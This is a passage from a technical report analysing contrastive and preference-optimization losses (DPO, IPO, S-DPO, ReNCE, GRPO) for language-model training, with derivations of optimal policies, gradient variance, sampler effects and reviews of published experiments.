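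Chehab and colleagues showed this for noise-contrastive estimation in general. When the noise samples vastly outnumber the data, or when the noise is already close to the data, the best noise distribution is proportional to the data distribution multiplied by the size of $g(y)$, measured in a suitable norm. This distribution gives extra weight to points whose probability changes most when the parameters change. In one example, they estimated the variance of a Gaussian from equal numbers of data and noise samples, and the best Gaussian noise had 3.84 times the variance of the data.

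This result has limited practical value, as the same researchers concluded a year later. In *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen (2023) write that the ideal noise may be only modestly better than noise that matches the data, and that it is hard to sample from. Constructing it would require already knowing the distribution that training is supposed to learn. Badly chosen noise is a bigger concern. The researchers cite a result by Lee and colleagues (2022) that the error can grow exponentially with the dimension when noise and data differ in their tails. A response of several hundred tokens is high-dimensional in much the same sense, which is a good reason to prefer samples from a recent copy of the policy over, say, randomly chosen texts.

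### The size and noise of the gradient

Since most preference training stops well before the optimum, the first steps may matter more than any asymptotic result. Suppose that the policy, the reference model and the sampler are all the same, as at the start of a SPIN round. Every score is zero, so the softmax loss pushes the positive up with strength $K/(K+1)$ and each negative down with strength $1/(K+1)$. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's own samples is zero, and the expected step is in the direction

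$$\beta\, \frac{K}{K+1}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\nabla \log \pi(y)].$$

This is the supervised fine-tuning gradient multiplied by $\beta K/(K+1)$. Goodfellow's factor of one half is the case $K = 1$, $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 0.05 with one negative, 0.08 with four and 0.094 with 16. It stays below 0.1 for any $K$, so using more negatives always less than doubles the first step. Optimizers that divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, such as RMSProp, largely cancel this difference.

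The noise changes more. Let $V_p$ be the variance of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the positives and $V_q$ its variance over the sampler's responses. The gradient from one list has variance $\beta^2 \left[K^2 V_p + K V_q\right]/(K+1)^2$. Dividing by the square of the multiplier gives the variance relative to the signal, $V_p + V_q/K$. When $V_p = V_q$, the relative variance is again $1 + 1/K$ times the value for supervised fine-tuning. Doubling $K$ halves only the negatives' term, $V_q/K$, while doubling the number of prompts in a batch halves both terms.

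The sigmoid loss behaves differently here, and its behaviour depends on how it weights the negatives.

| Loss | Multiplier on the supervised gradient | Relative variance | With K = 16 and equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | βK/(K+1) | V_p + V_q/K | 1.06 |
| Sigmoid with log K correction | βK/(K+1) | V_p + V_q/K | 1.06 |
| Sigmoid, averaged negatives | β/2 | V_p + V_q/K | 1.06 |
| Sigmoid, summed negatives | β/2 | V_p + K·V_q | 17 |

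Under the plain summed loss, each extra negative adds noise to the first step but no signal. Word2vec can avoid this by lowering all its scores by $\log K$, but a policy's scores cannot all fall by that amount.

As training separates the positives from the negatives, a larger $K$ also keeps the gradient alive for longer. Chen, Tan and colleagues write the softmax gradient for one prompt as

$$-\beta\, w \left[ \nabla \log \pi(y^+) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \nabla \log \pi(y_k) \right], \qquad w = \frac{\sum_k e^{s(y_k)}}{e^{s(y^+)} + \sum_k e^{s(y_k)}}, \qquad a_k = \frac{e^{s(y_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s(y_j)}}.$$

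If the positive leads every negative by the same gap $d$, the overall weight is $w = K/(K + e^{d})$. At a gap of 3, $w$ is 0.05 with one negative, 0.17 with four and 0.44 with 16. With several negatives, the weights $a_k$ are larger for the harder ones. As $K$ grows, the weighted sum approaches the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over $f$, which is the term that maximum likelihood for $f$ would use.

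Chen, Tan and colleagues also point to their validation curves, in which the S-DPO loss falls faster and further than the DPO loss. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the S-DPO loss has twice as far to fall. With three negatives, its softmax loss starts at $\log 4$, or 1.39, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69.

### Experiments that vary K

Ma and Collins's language-modelling test on the Penn Treebank comes closest to the theory's setting. They sampled the negatives according to overall word frequency. The table gives the perplexities of the small and large networks for each number of negatives.

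| Negatives | Small, softmax | Small, sigmoid | Large, softmax | Large, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 113.8 | 106.8 | 79.3 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 112.9 | 105.6 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| 800 | 111.9 | 105.3 | 77.8 | 75.7 |
| 1,600 | 110.6 | 104.8 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 111.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

By the $1 + 1/K$ rule, going from 200 to 1,600 negatives should make no visible difference, since the factor only falls from 1.005 to 1.0006. Yet the small network's perplexity under the softmax loss fell by 3%. The likely reason is that the sampler draws words by frequency and ignores the context, so even 200 samples often include none that could plausibly come next. This test therefore belongs in the lower rows of the table on poor samplers. The sigmoid loss gained less from extra negatives, and on the large network it gained nothing after 400. Both losses also did better than maximum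 likelihood, which the asymptotic theory rules out for a correct model with unlimited data, so some other effect, such as less overfitting, must have outweighed the extra variance.

Ma and Collins's simulations, where a correct model was available, matched the theory. The softmax loss came close to maximum likelihood as $K$ grew, and with a large dataset a very small $K$ was enough.

The most direct test of $K$ under the softmax loss in preference training comes from recommendation. Chen, Tan and colleagues trained S-DPO on LastFM, a music dataset, with 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 random negatives at $\beta = 1$. Accuracy kept improving up to 15, the largest number their resources allowed. Random titles are a poor match for what a user would choose next, so gains should continue past three or four negatives.

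A control on three datasets split the same three negatives into three ordinary DPO pairs. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model named the item the user chose.

| Training | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one negative | 63.4 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| DPO, three negatives in separate pairs | 64.1 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 64.8 | 52.6 | 66.6 |

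Using more negatives, in whatever form, accounted for nearly all of the gain on Goodreads and about half on LastFM. MovieLens is the only dataset where the softmax loss itself seems to matter much. But the MovieLens scores are all multiples of 1/95, which suggests 95 test cases. If so, the whole advantage is three more correct answers. The softmax loss has a clearer advantage in computation, because it processes four responses for each prompt, while three separate pairs require six.

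Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran SPACE on Mistral-7B with three and seven generated responses for each human-annotated one, so that the $\log K$ correction in its loss took effect. The scores are averages over the same ten benchmarks, and the times are for one round on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Negatives per positive | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Hours generating | Hours training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
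| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 0.83 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 6.20 | 12.23 |

The variance factors for one, three and seven negatives are 2, 1.33 and 1.14, so most of the benefit should come from the first two extra negatives. This happened in the first round, but by the third round the benefit had disappeared. If sampling noise were limiting the scores, the extra negatives should have kept helping, because the rule is most accurate when the sampler is close to the data, as it should be in later rounds.

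Most of the first-round gain came from one benchmark. The score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 27.0 with one negative to 36.1 with three, which accounts for 0.9 of the 1.1 points. On GSM8K, the third-round score fell from 45.6 with one negative to 41.4 with three and 41.5 with seven. The variance formula cannot explain why one skill improves while another declines. The runs with more negatives also trained for longer, so some of the differences may come from the extra training and not from $K$.

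Sampling new negatives for a second round was a better use of computing time than using more negatives in one round. Two rounds with one negative took about 8 hours and scored 51.48, while one round with three negatives took more than 11 hours and scored 51.25. Wang, Chen and colleagues used one negative in their main experiments to save computing time. When they kept the first round's negatives and trained for more passes, the scores levelled off below those of the second round.

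An older line of work holds that too many negatives harm training. Wu, Wu and Huang (2021), in *Rethinking InfoNCE*, argued that the best $K$ is finite when labels are noisy. A reader may have liked a news article they did not click, and the more such articles a list contains, the more likely it is that one of them should rank above the positive. They counted a list as good for training if its label was right and the model's prediction was wrong, and as bad if the label was wrong and the prediction was right. They then looked for the $K$ that gave the best balance of good and bad lists over a training run. The predicted values were 4 for news recommendation, about 20 for film recommendation and 180 for matching headlines to articles, where the labels were cleanest. Measured performance peaked at about the same values.

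The agreement is striking, but the argument depends on a weighting constant that Wu and colleagues set to 0.9 from their own experiments, and on the assumption that errors in the labels and in the predictions are independent. It also conflicts with the density-ratio derivation. If the negatives are independent samples, a good response among them is an ordinary draw from $q$, not a labelling error. The formula already accounts for such draws, so they do not move the optimum at any $K$. Wu and colleagues did measure peaks, but these could come from overfitting or limited training. In the news task, they could also come from the source of the negatives, which were articles that the same reader had seen on the same page and passed over.

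## When the negatives are the losers of a comparison

In many preference datasets, one sampler $q$ supplies all $K+1$ responses and a judge picks the winner, so the negatives are not independent samples. The judge may be a person, a reward model or a program that checks answers. The target therefore depends on how the judge chooses rather than on the density ratio between two separate sources.

### Judges who follow Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce

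Under the Bradley–Terry model for pairs and the Plackett–Luce model for longer lists, the judge picks each response with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Both make the strong assumption that the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$ whatever else is on the list.

If the judge satisfies it, the earlier argument for the softmax optimum carries over, with $e^{r(y)}$ in place of the density ratio. The best scores are therefore $s(y) = r(y) + c$, and the target is the optimum of the RLHF objective:

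$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best scores depend on neither $q$ nor $K$, because the sampler only determines how often each list comes up, and the same scores are best for every list. The sampler must be able to produce every response, but the candidates on a list need not be independent.

In the running example, let $e^{r}$ be 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for C. The judge then prefers C to B and B to A 71% of the time, and C to A 86% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ the target is $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, whether the candidates come from the reference model, an older model or a uniform distribution. When the positives came from a separate source, C's probability ranged from 9% to 63% depending on the sampler.

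### Why winner and loser frequencies mislead

Applying the density-ratio formula to judged pairs, with winners as samples from one distribution and losers as samples from another, can produce a large error because the winner and loser of a pair are not independent. Pan and colleagues assume independence "for simplicity" when they prove the formula for DPO.

Suppose the sampler produces $a$ and $b$ equally often, and $a$ wins 90% of their comparisons. A quarter of the pairs contain $a$ twice, a quarter contain $b$ twice, and half contain both. So $a$ makes up $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 70\%$ of the winners and 30% of the losers, and for $b$ the shares are reversed. Dividing $a$'s ratio of winner share to loser share by $b$'s gives odds of $(0.7/0.3)/(0.3/0.7) = 5.4$, but DPO fits the true odds of $a$ beating $b$, which are 9. If the developer discards pairs of identical responses, the same calculation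 gives 81.

The error shrinks as the lists grow. The table keeps the same judge and sampler, with Plackett–Luce choices from longer lists.

| Losers per winner | Share of $a$ among winners | Share of $a$ among losers | Odds from frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 5.44 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 8.09 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 8.96 |

Removing the winner from a long list hardly changes the distribution of the rest, so the losers look like ordinary samples from $q$ and are nearly independent of the winner.

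The sigmoid loss, however, fits the frequencies. It scores each response separately, so its optimum depends only on how often a response wins and how often it loses, and with one negative it fits odds of 5.4. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds enter the policy to the tenth power, so with a uniform reference model the softmax target makes $a$ about 3.5 billion times as likely as $b$, while the sigmoid loss makes it about 23 million times as likely. Neither policy would ever produce $b$ in practice, but the difference matters for closer contests. The sigmoid optimum also depends on the sampler again: if $a$ makes up 90% of the samples, the frequencies imply odds of 7.2.

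### Preferences that no reward can explain

Real judges rarely satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be any set of pairwise preferences, and let

$$W(y) = \sum_{y'} q(y')\, P(y \succ y')$$

be the average win rate of $y$ against the sampler, counting a comparison with itself as one half. The derivative of the expected DPO loss with respect to $s(y)$ is zero when

$$\sum_{y'} q(y')\, \sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big) = W(y).$$

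At its optimum, then, DPO predicts every response's average win rate correctly, though it may be wrong about particular pairs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives this condition and proves that the solution is the same for every sampler only if the preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry. If the sampler puts nearly all its weight on two responses, DPO must match that pair's win rate. Scores that are optimal for every sampler must therefore match every pair's win rate, which makes the preferences Bradley–Terry.

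A related method has an explicit solution. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define a family of objectives that reward the policy for an increasing function $\Psi$ of its chance of beating a sampled response, with the usual KL penalty. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and preferences are Bradley–Terry, the optimum is the same as DPO's. If $\Psi$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is identity preference optimization (IPO), with the loss

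$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

For a pair with win rate $P$ and score gap $d$, the expected loss is $d^2 - (2P-1)\,d + \frac14$, which is lowest at $d = P - \frac12$. Setting the derivative for a single response to zero across all its opponents gives $s(y) = W(y) + c$, so

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{W(y)/\beta}.$$

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves the same formula, with $\beta$ where this report has $1/\beta$. Average win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$.

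IPO's target depends on the sampler even when the judge follows Bradley–Terry. With the judge from the running example and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO multiplies the reference model's odds of C over B by 6.1 if the candidates come from the reference model, and by 7.5 if they come from the distribution $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$. DPO multiplies them by 9,537 in both cases.

For general preferences, the sampler can determine which response ranks first. The left side of DPO's condition increases with $s(y)$, so DPO and IPO both rank the scores in order of $W$. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. A beats each of the others, but with a uniform sampler B has a higher average win rate than A, 0.62 compared with 0.57, because it beats C so often. If the judge stays the same but the sampler draws A, B and C in the proportions $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, C is rare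 and A leads by 0.56 to 0.51. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with a uniform reference model, DPO makes B about nine times as likely as A with the uniform sampler, and A about ten times as likely as B with the other.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* contains general versions of this result for IPO. No fixed sampler always makes a response that beats all others the most probable, though for any particular set of preferences some sampler does. For some consistently ordered preferences, the choice of sampler can put the best response anywhere except last. But every sampler preserves the order if preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking, so that the best response beats the third at least as often as it beats the second. The example violates this condition, which would require A to beat C at least 95% of the time.

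The sampler also affects how sharply the policy concentrates. Two good responses both beat a bad one nearly every time, so comparing them with it reveals little about which is better. Sampling stronger opponents widens the gap between the two good responses, as in the change from 6.1 to 7.5. The paper proves this for IPO under a condition on the preferences that holds, for example, when a few good responses compete and a long tail of bad ones loses to all of them. Its theorem for DPO is weaker, covering only small changes in the sampler and weighted averages of the gaps. Under exact Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO's solution doesn't depend on the sampler, so the effect disappears.

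### When the policy supplies its own candidates

Developers often repeat the process, sampling new candidates from the trained policy and sometimes replacing the reference model too. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* describes these choices with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. The reference model in round $t$ is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, and the sampler is $\lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is fixed.

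A Bradley–Terry judge is the simplest case for DPO. If each round reaches its minimum, then

$$\log \pi_{t+1} = \alpha \log \pi_t + (1-\alpha) \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r}{\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

The optimum doesn't depend on the sampler, so drawing candidates from the policy doesn't change it, but replacing the reference model does. For $\alpha < 1$ the policy settles at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/(\beta(1-\alpha))}$, normalized, which is the single-round target with $\beta(1-\alpha)$ in place of $\beta$. For $\alpha = 1$ it never settles, and after $t$ rounds it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{t r/\beta}$, which is the single-round target with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$. In the running example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, C's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50, 0.77 and 0.90 over the first three rounds, and reaches 0.9998 after ten. SPIN also replaces the reference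 model, but it can settle because its positives come from a fixed source.

The paper proves a similar collapse onto one response for both IPO and DPO whenever the preferences have the strict form of the distance property and $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha < 1$, every response keeps some probability, though perhaps very little. The paper's bound doesn't establish its claim that on-policy sampling is one of the causes of collapse, because the bound contains the factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is zero when all the candidates come from the policy.

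Cyclic preferences cause oscillation instead. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\frac12 + a$, and start from a uniform reference model. The uniform policy is a resting point, but the paper shows that the policy moves away from it and keeps circling if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1 \ \text{ for IPO}, \qquad \alpha^2 + \frac{16\, a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1 \ \text{ for DPO}.$$

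With a fixed reference model, all candidates sampled from the policy, and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO becomes unstable when each response in a cycle beats the next more than 67% of the time. For DPO the threshold is 54%, so even a very mild cycle makes it unstable.

These conditions assume that every round reaches its minimum. If each round moves the log-probabilities only a fraction $\eta$ of the way there, the same linear analysis shows that DPO with a fixed reference model is stable when $\eta < 2/(1 + X^2)$, where $X = 4a\lambda/(\sqrt3\,\beta)$. For a cycle with 75% win rates at $\beta = 0.1$, $\eta$ must be below about 6%. With $\alpha = 1$, stopping each round early only slows the growth of the oscillation, because each round still multiplies the deviation by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2 X^2}$, which is above 1.

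The paper tests the theory by simulating these updates on preferences from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. The researchers took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of five rated attributes at random, such as correctness or verbosity, and turned the difference in ratings into a win probability. Of the resulting sets of preferences, they kept the 4,924 with the distance property and the 118 with cycles.

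During 3,000 rounds of IPO, oscillation on the cyclic sets grew with $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $1/\beta$. On the other sets, a larger $\alpha$ or a smaller $\beta$ drove the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, towards zero. More on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy for both DPO and IPO. This agrees with the factor in the bound but not with the paper's warning. For DPO, the strength of the oscillations hardly depended on $\alpha$.

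These results confirm the algebra on a wide range of preferences, but the simulations used no language model, and each policy was a distribution over four responses. The cycles are partly an artefact of judging different pairs by different attributes. Even so, they appeared in only 1.6% of the prompts.

### Winners with the highest reward-model score

A common recipe is to sample several responses, score them with a reward model and keep the highest-scoring one as the winner. The judge is then deterministic, so if C always beats B, the log-odds are infinite, and widening the gap between their scores under the policy always lowers the loss. No finite scores minimize the softmax loss, and for every $\beta$ the policy moves towards giving the top-scoring response every time. The size of the reward difference has no effect either, so a winner ahead by 0.01 counts as much as one ahead by 5.

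This objection to DPO motivated IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarizes it by saying that DPO overfits when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, and the KL penalty no longer restrains it. The objection also applies to human judges, because most datasets contain each pair only once, and a single comparison always gives the winner an observed win rate of 100%. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic bandit experiment (a choice among a few fixed options) in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

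IPO's target stays finite because $W(y)$ is then the share of the sampler's responses that $y$ beats, with ties counting half. Suppose the judge always ranks C above B and B above A, and the reference model supplies the candidates. The average win rates are 0.25 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.90 for C. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target over (A, B, C) is $(0.003, 0.109, 0.887)$, while DPO's limit is $(0, 0, 1)$.

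*Preference as Reward* objects that IPO, like DPO, controls only ratios of probabilities, which leaves the probabilities themselves underdetermined and lets probability leak to unseen outputs.

Short training runs depend more on the first steps, when the softmax loss pushes the winner up with strength $K/(K+1)$ and each loser down with strength $1/(K+1)$. Let $w(y)$ be the share of winners that are $y$. On average $y$ appears $(K+1)\,q(y)$ times per list, so it loses $(K+1)\,q(y) - w(y)$ times. The net push is

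$$\frac{K}{K+1}\, w(y) - \frac{(K+1)\,q(y) - w(y)}{K+1} = w(y) - q(y).$$

Training therefore starts by moving from the sampler towards the distribution of winners, which depends on $K$. With the deterministic judge and two candidates, A, B and C win with probabilities $(0.25, 0.39, 0.36)$, and the first step raises the probabilities of both B and C. With five candidates, they win with probabilities $(0.03, 0.30, 0.67)$, so C gains much more and B, the middle response, no longer gains.

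### Answers that a checker marks right or wrong

For mathematics and code, a program can often check each answer by itself, comparing it with a known solution or running tests. The marked-correct answers become positives and the others negatives. Let $c(y)$ be the probability that the checker marks $y$ as correct. The positives then follow a distribution proportional to $q(y)\,c(y)$ and the negatives one proportional to $q(y)\,(1-c(y))$. Because the checker marks each answer separately, positives and negatives are independent once we know how many there are of each. The density-ratio formula applies again, and $q$ cancels:

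$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{c(y)}{1-c(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The odds of acceptance are 19 for a correct answer and 0.0204 for a wrong one, a ratio of 931. A model that is right 30% of the time has a target accuracy of 99.7% at $\beta = 1$.

The formula also shows how a checker's quirks can dominate the target. If the checker accepts 95% of correct answers in one format but only 60% in another, which it sometimes fails to parse, the odds of acceptance differ by a factor of 12.7. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target then favours the first format by a factor of about 100 billion, even though the answers in both formats are correct.

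If the checker is perfect, no correct answer appears among the negatives. The loss then has no finite minimum and does not determine the relative probabilities of the correct answers. The same problem arises when a fixed sampler misses responses that the positives cover.

### ReNCE

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, apply the softmax loss to this kind of data. In each iteration the current policy, frozen as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes eight answers to every problem. A correct answer in the required box earns a reward of 1, a wrong one in a box 0.1, and anything else 0. The answers with the highest reward in the group form the positive set $\mathcal{P}$, and the others form the negative set $\mathcal{N}$. The loss is

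$$L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \log \frac{e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)} + \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{N}} e^{s(y')}} + \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} + 0.5\,\big(r_{\max} - r(y)\big).$$

The second term of the score is a margin that raises each negative's score, so training pushes the negative down further. The KL term grows without limit as the policy's probability of any answer that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ could produce approaches zero, so the loss has a finite minimum within each iteration even with perfect labels. The method trains only on problems where at least half of the answers fall outside the positive set, and it permanently drops problems where more than 80% fall inside it.

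Zhang and Stratos trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. They compared ReNCE with DPO on regularly refreshed pairs and with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and its extension DAPO. The table separates the two AIME competition sets from the other four.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Other four | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
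| No training | 32.5 | 19.2 | 56.7 | 46.4 |
| DPO, refreshed pairs | 37.5 | 31.7 | 69.4 | 57.8 |
| GRPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 67.4 | 60.3 |
| DAPO | 49.2 | 35.8 | 71.4 | 61.8 |
| ReNCE | 53.3 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 63.0 |

ReNCE has the best average, but its lead over DAPO comes from the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. DAPO is ahead on the other four benchmarks.

The choice of problems mattered more than any part of the loss. With the usual filter, which removes only problems where all the answers have the same reward, ReNCE's average fell from 63.0 to 58.9, below both GRPO and DAPO. DAPO scored about the same with either filter. ReNCE's advantage therefore comes from using its loss and filter together. Removing the KL term lowered the average by 1.6 points, and making 128 updates between rounds of sampling instead of 16, also without the KL term, lowered it by 2.6.

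Removing the margin reduced performance by only 0.1 points. At the start, when all scores are zero, the positive's push with four negatives is already 0.80, and the margin for wrong boxed answers raises it only to 0.86. The push is therefore strong even without the margin, contrary to Zhang and Stratos's argument that zero scores make the early updates weak.

A further experiment compared losses on the same groups of answers, with the strict filter and no margin.

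| Loss | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Each positive against all negatives | 62.9 |
| As above, with the other positives in the denominator | 60.6 |
| DPO on all positive–negative pairs | 60.2 |
| DPO on one random pair | 60.2 |

This is one of the more direct tests of using several negatives at once, since the all-pairs version has the same positives and negatives. With noisy labels, the two losses would also have the same target, so the 2.7-point gain would have to come from how training proceeds, perhaps because the softmax loss concentrates on the hardest negatives in each group. The size of the gain is uncertain because about three quarters of it is again on the AIME sets.

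In theory, putting the other positives in the denominator helps because it penalizes differences between the scores of correct answers, so their relative probabilities are no longer arbitrary. But it also weakens the push on those answers. With four correct answers out of eight, the initial push on each falls from 0.20 to 0.125. In this experiment, the weaker push seems to have outweighed the benefit.

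### How GRPO compares

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of $G$ answers without explicitly labeling them positive or negative. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Each answer's log-probability then moves in proportion to its advantage.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is a contrast between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. The mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma_G = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so a correct answer has advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma_G)$ and a wrong one $-k/(G\sigma_G)$. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the incorrect answers. Adding up all $G$ contributions gives

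$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k\,\frac{G-k}{G\sigma_G}\, g_+ - (G-k)\,\frac{k}{G\sigma_G}\, g_-\right] = \sigma_G\,(g_+ - g_-).$$

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. It holds for the first step after sampling, before GRPO's clipping and KL penalty have any effect. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by $\sigma_G$, has $\sigma_G^2$ as the coefficient instead. DAPO discards the groups where $\sigma_G$ is zero.

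The first step of the softmax loss has the same direction. At zero scores and without a margin, each positive has a push of $m/(m+1)$ against $m$ negatives, and averaging over the positives gives $\beta\,\frac{m}{m+1}\,(g_+ - g_-)$. DPO on all pairs gives $\frac{\beta}{2}\,(g_+ - g_-)$. So on a single problem, all these methods first move the policy in the same direction, but they weight problems differently. The table shows these weights for groups of eight, without the common factor $\beta$ for the softmax loss and DPO.

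| Correct answers | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Softmax loss | DPO, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The softmax loss gives more weight to hard problems, which have more negatives. This weighting does not explain why ReNCE needs to avoid easy problems, because GRPO weights them similarly. A problem with seven correct answers gets 0.63 times the weight of one with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers under the softmax loss, and 0.66 times under GRPO. The difficulty with easy problems probably arises later in the 16 updates on each batch, when the loss still contrasts all seven positives with a single wrong answer.

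A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong contributes nothing under any of these methods. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded solve rates on the 215,608 problems in Big-Math that 44% of groups of eight are all correct or all wrong. They also calculate how many answers a group must contain for GRPO's average step to reach 95% of the size it has with large groups. This takes 11 answers for a problem the model solves half the time and 69 for one it solves 5% of the time.

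After the first step, the methods diverge. Gaikwad (2025) proves in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* that GRPO cannot be rewritten as DPO, because a pair's weight depends on the rest of its group. By the identity above, a right–wrong pair in a group of eight has weight 0.047 if the group has one correct answer and 0.031 if it has four. A pair's weight also depends on the rest of its group in the softmax loss with several negatives.

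The largest difference is in the optimum. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the policy that maximizes GRPO's objective, without clipping, when the previous policy has success rate $u$. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{\mathbb{1}[y \text{ correct}]}{\beta \sqrt{u(1-u)}}\right),$$

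where the numerator is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is finite even with perfect labels, because GRPO maximizes a bounded reward instead of fitting the odds of being correct. All correct answers gain by the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had under the reference model.

Mroueh also proves that, under mild assumptions, repeating the update leads to a success rate above the reference model's, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$ and a reference model that is right 30% of the time, the rate settles at about 54%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is at least 20, because $\sqrt{u(1-u)}$ is at most one half. A single exact update then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least 485 million. At that setting, GRPO's optimum is almost as extreme as the softmax loss's limit, except that it preserves the variety among correct answers.
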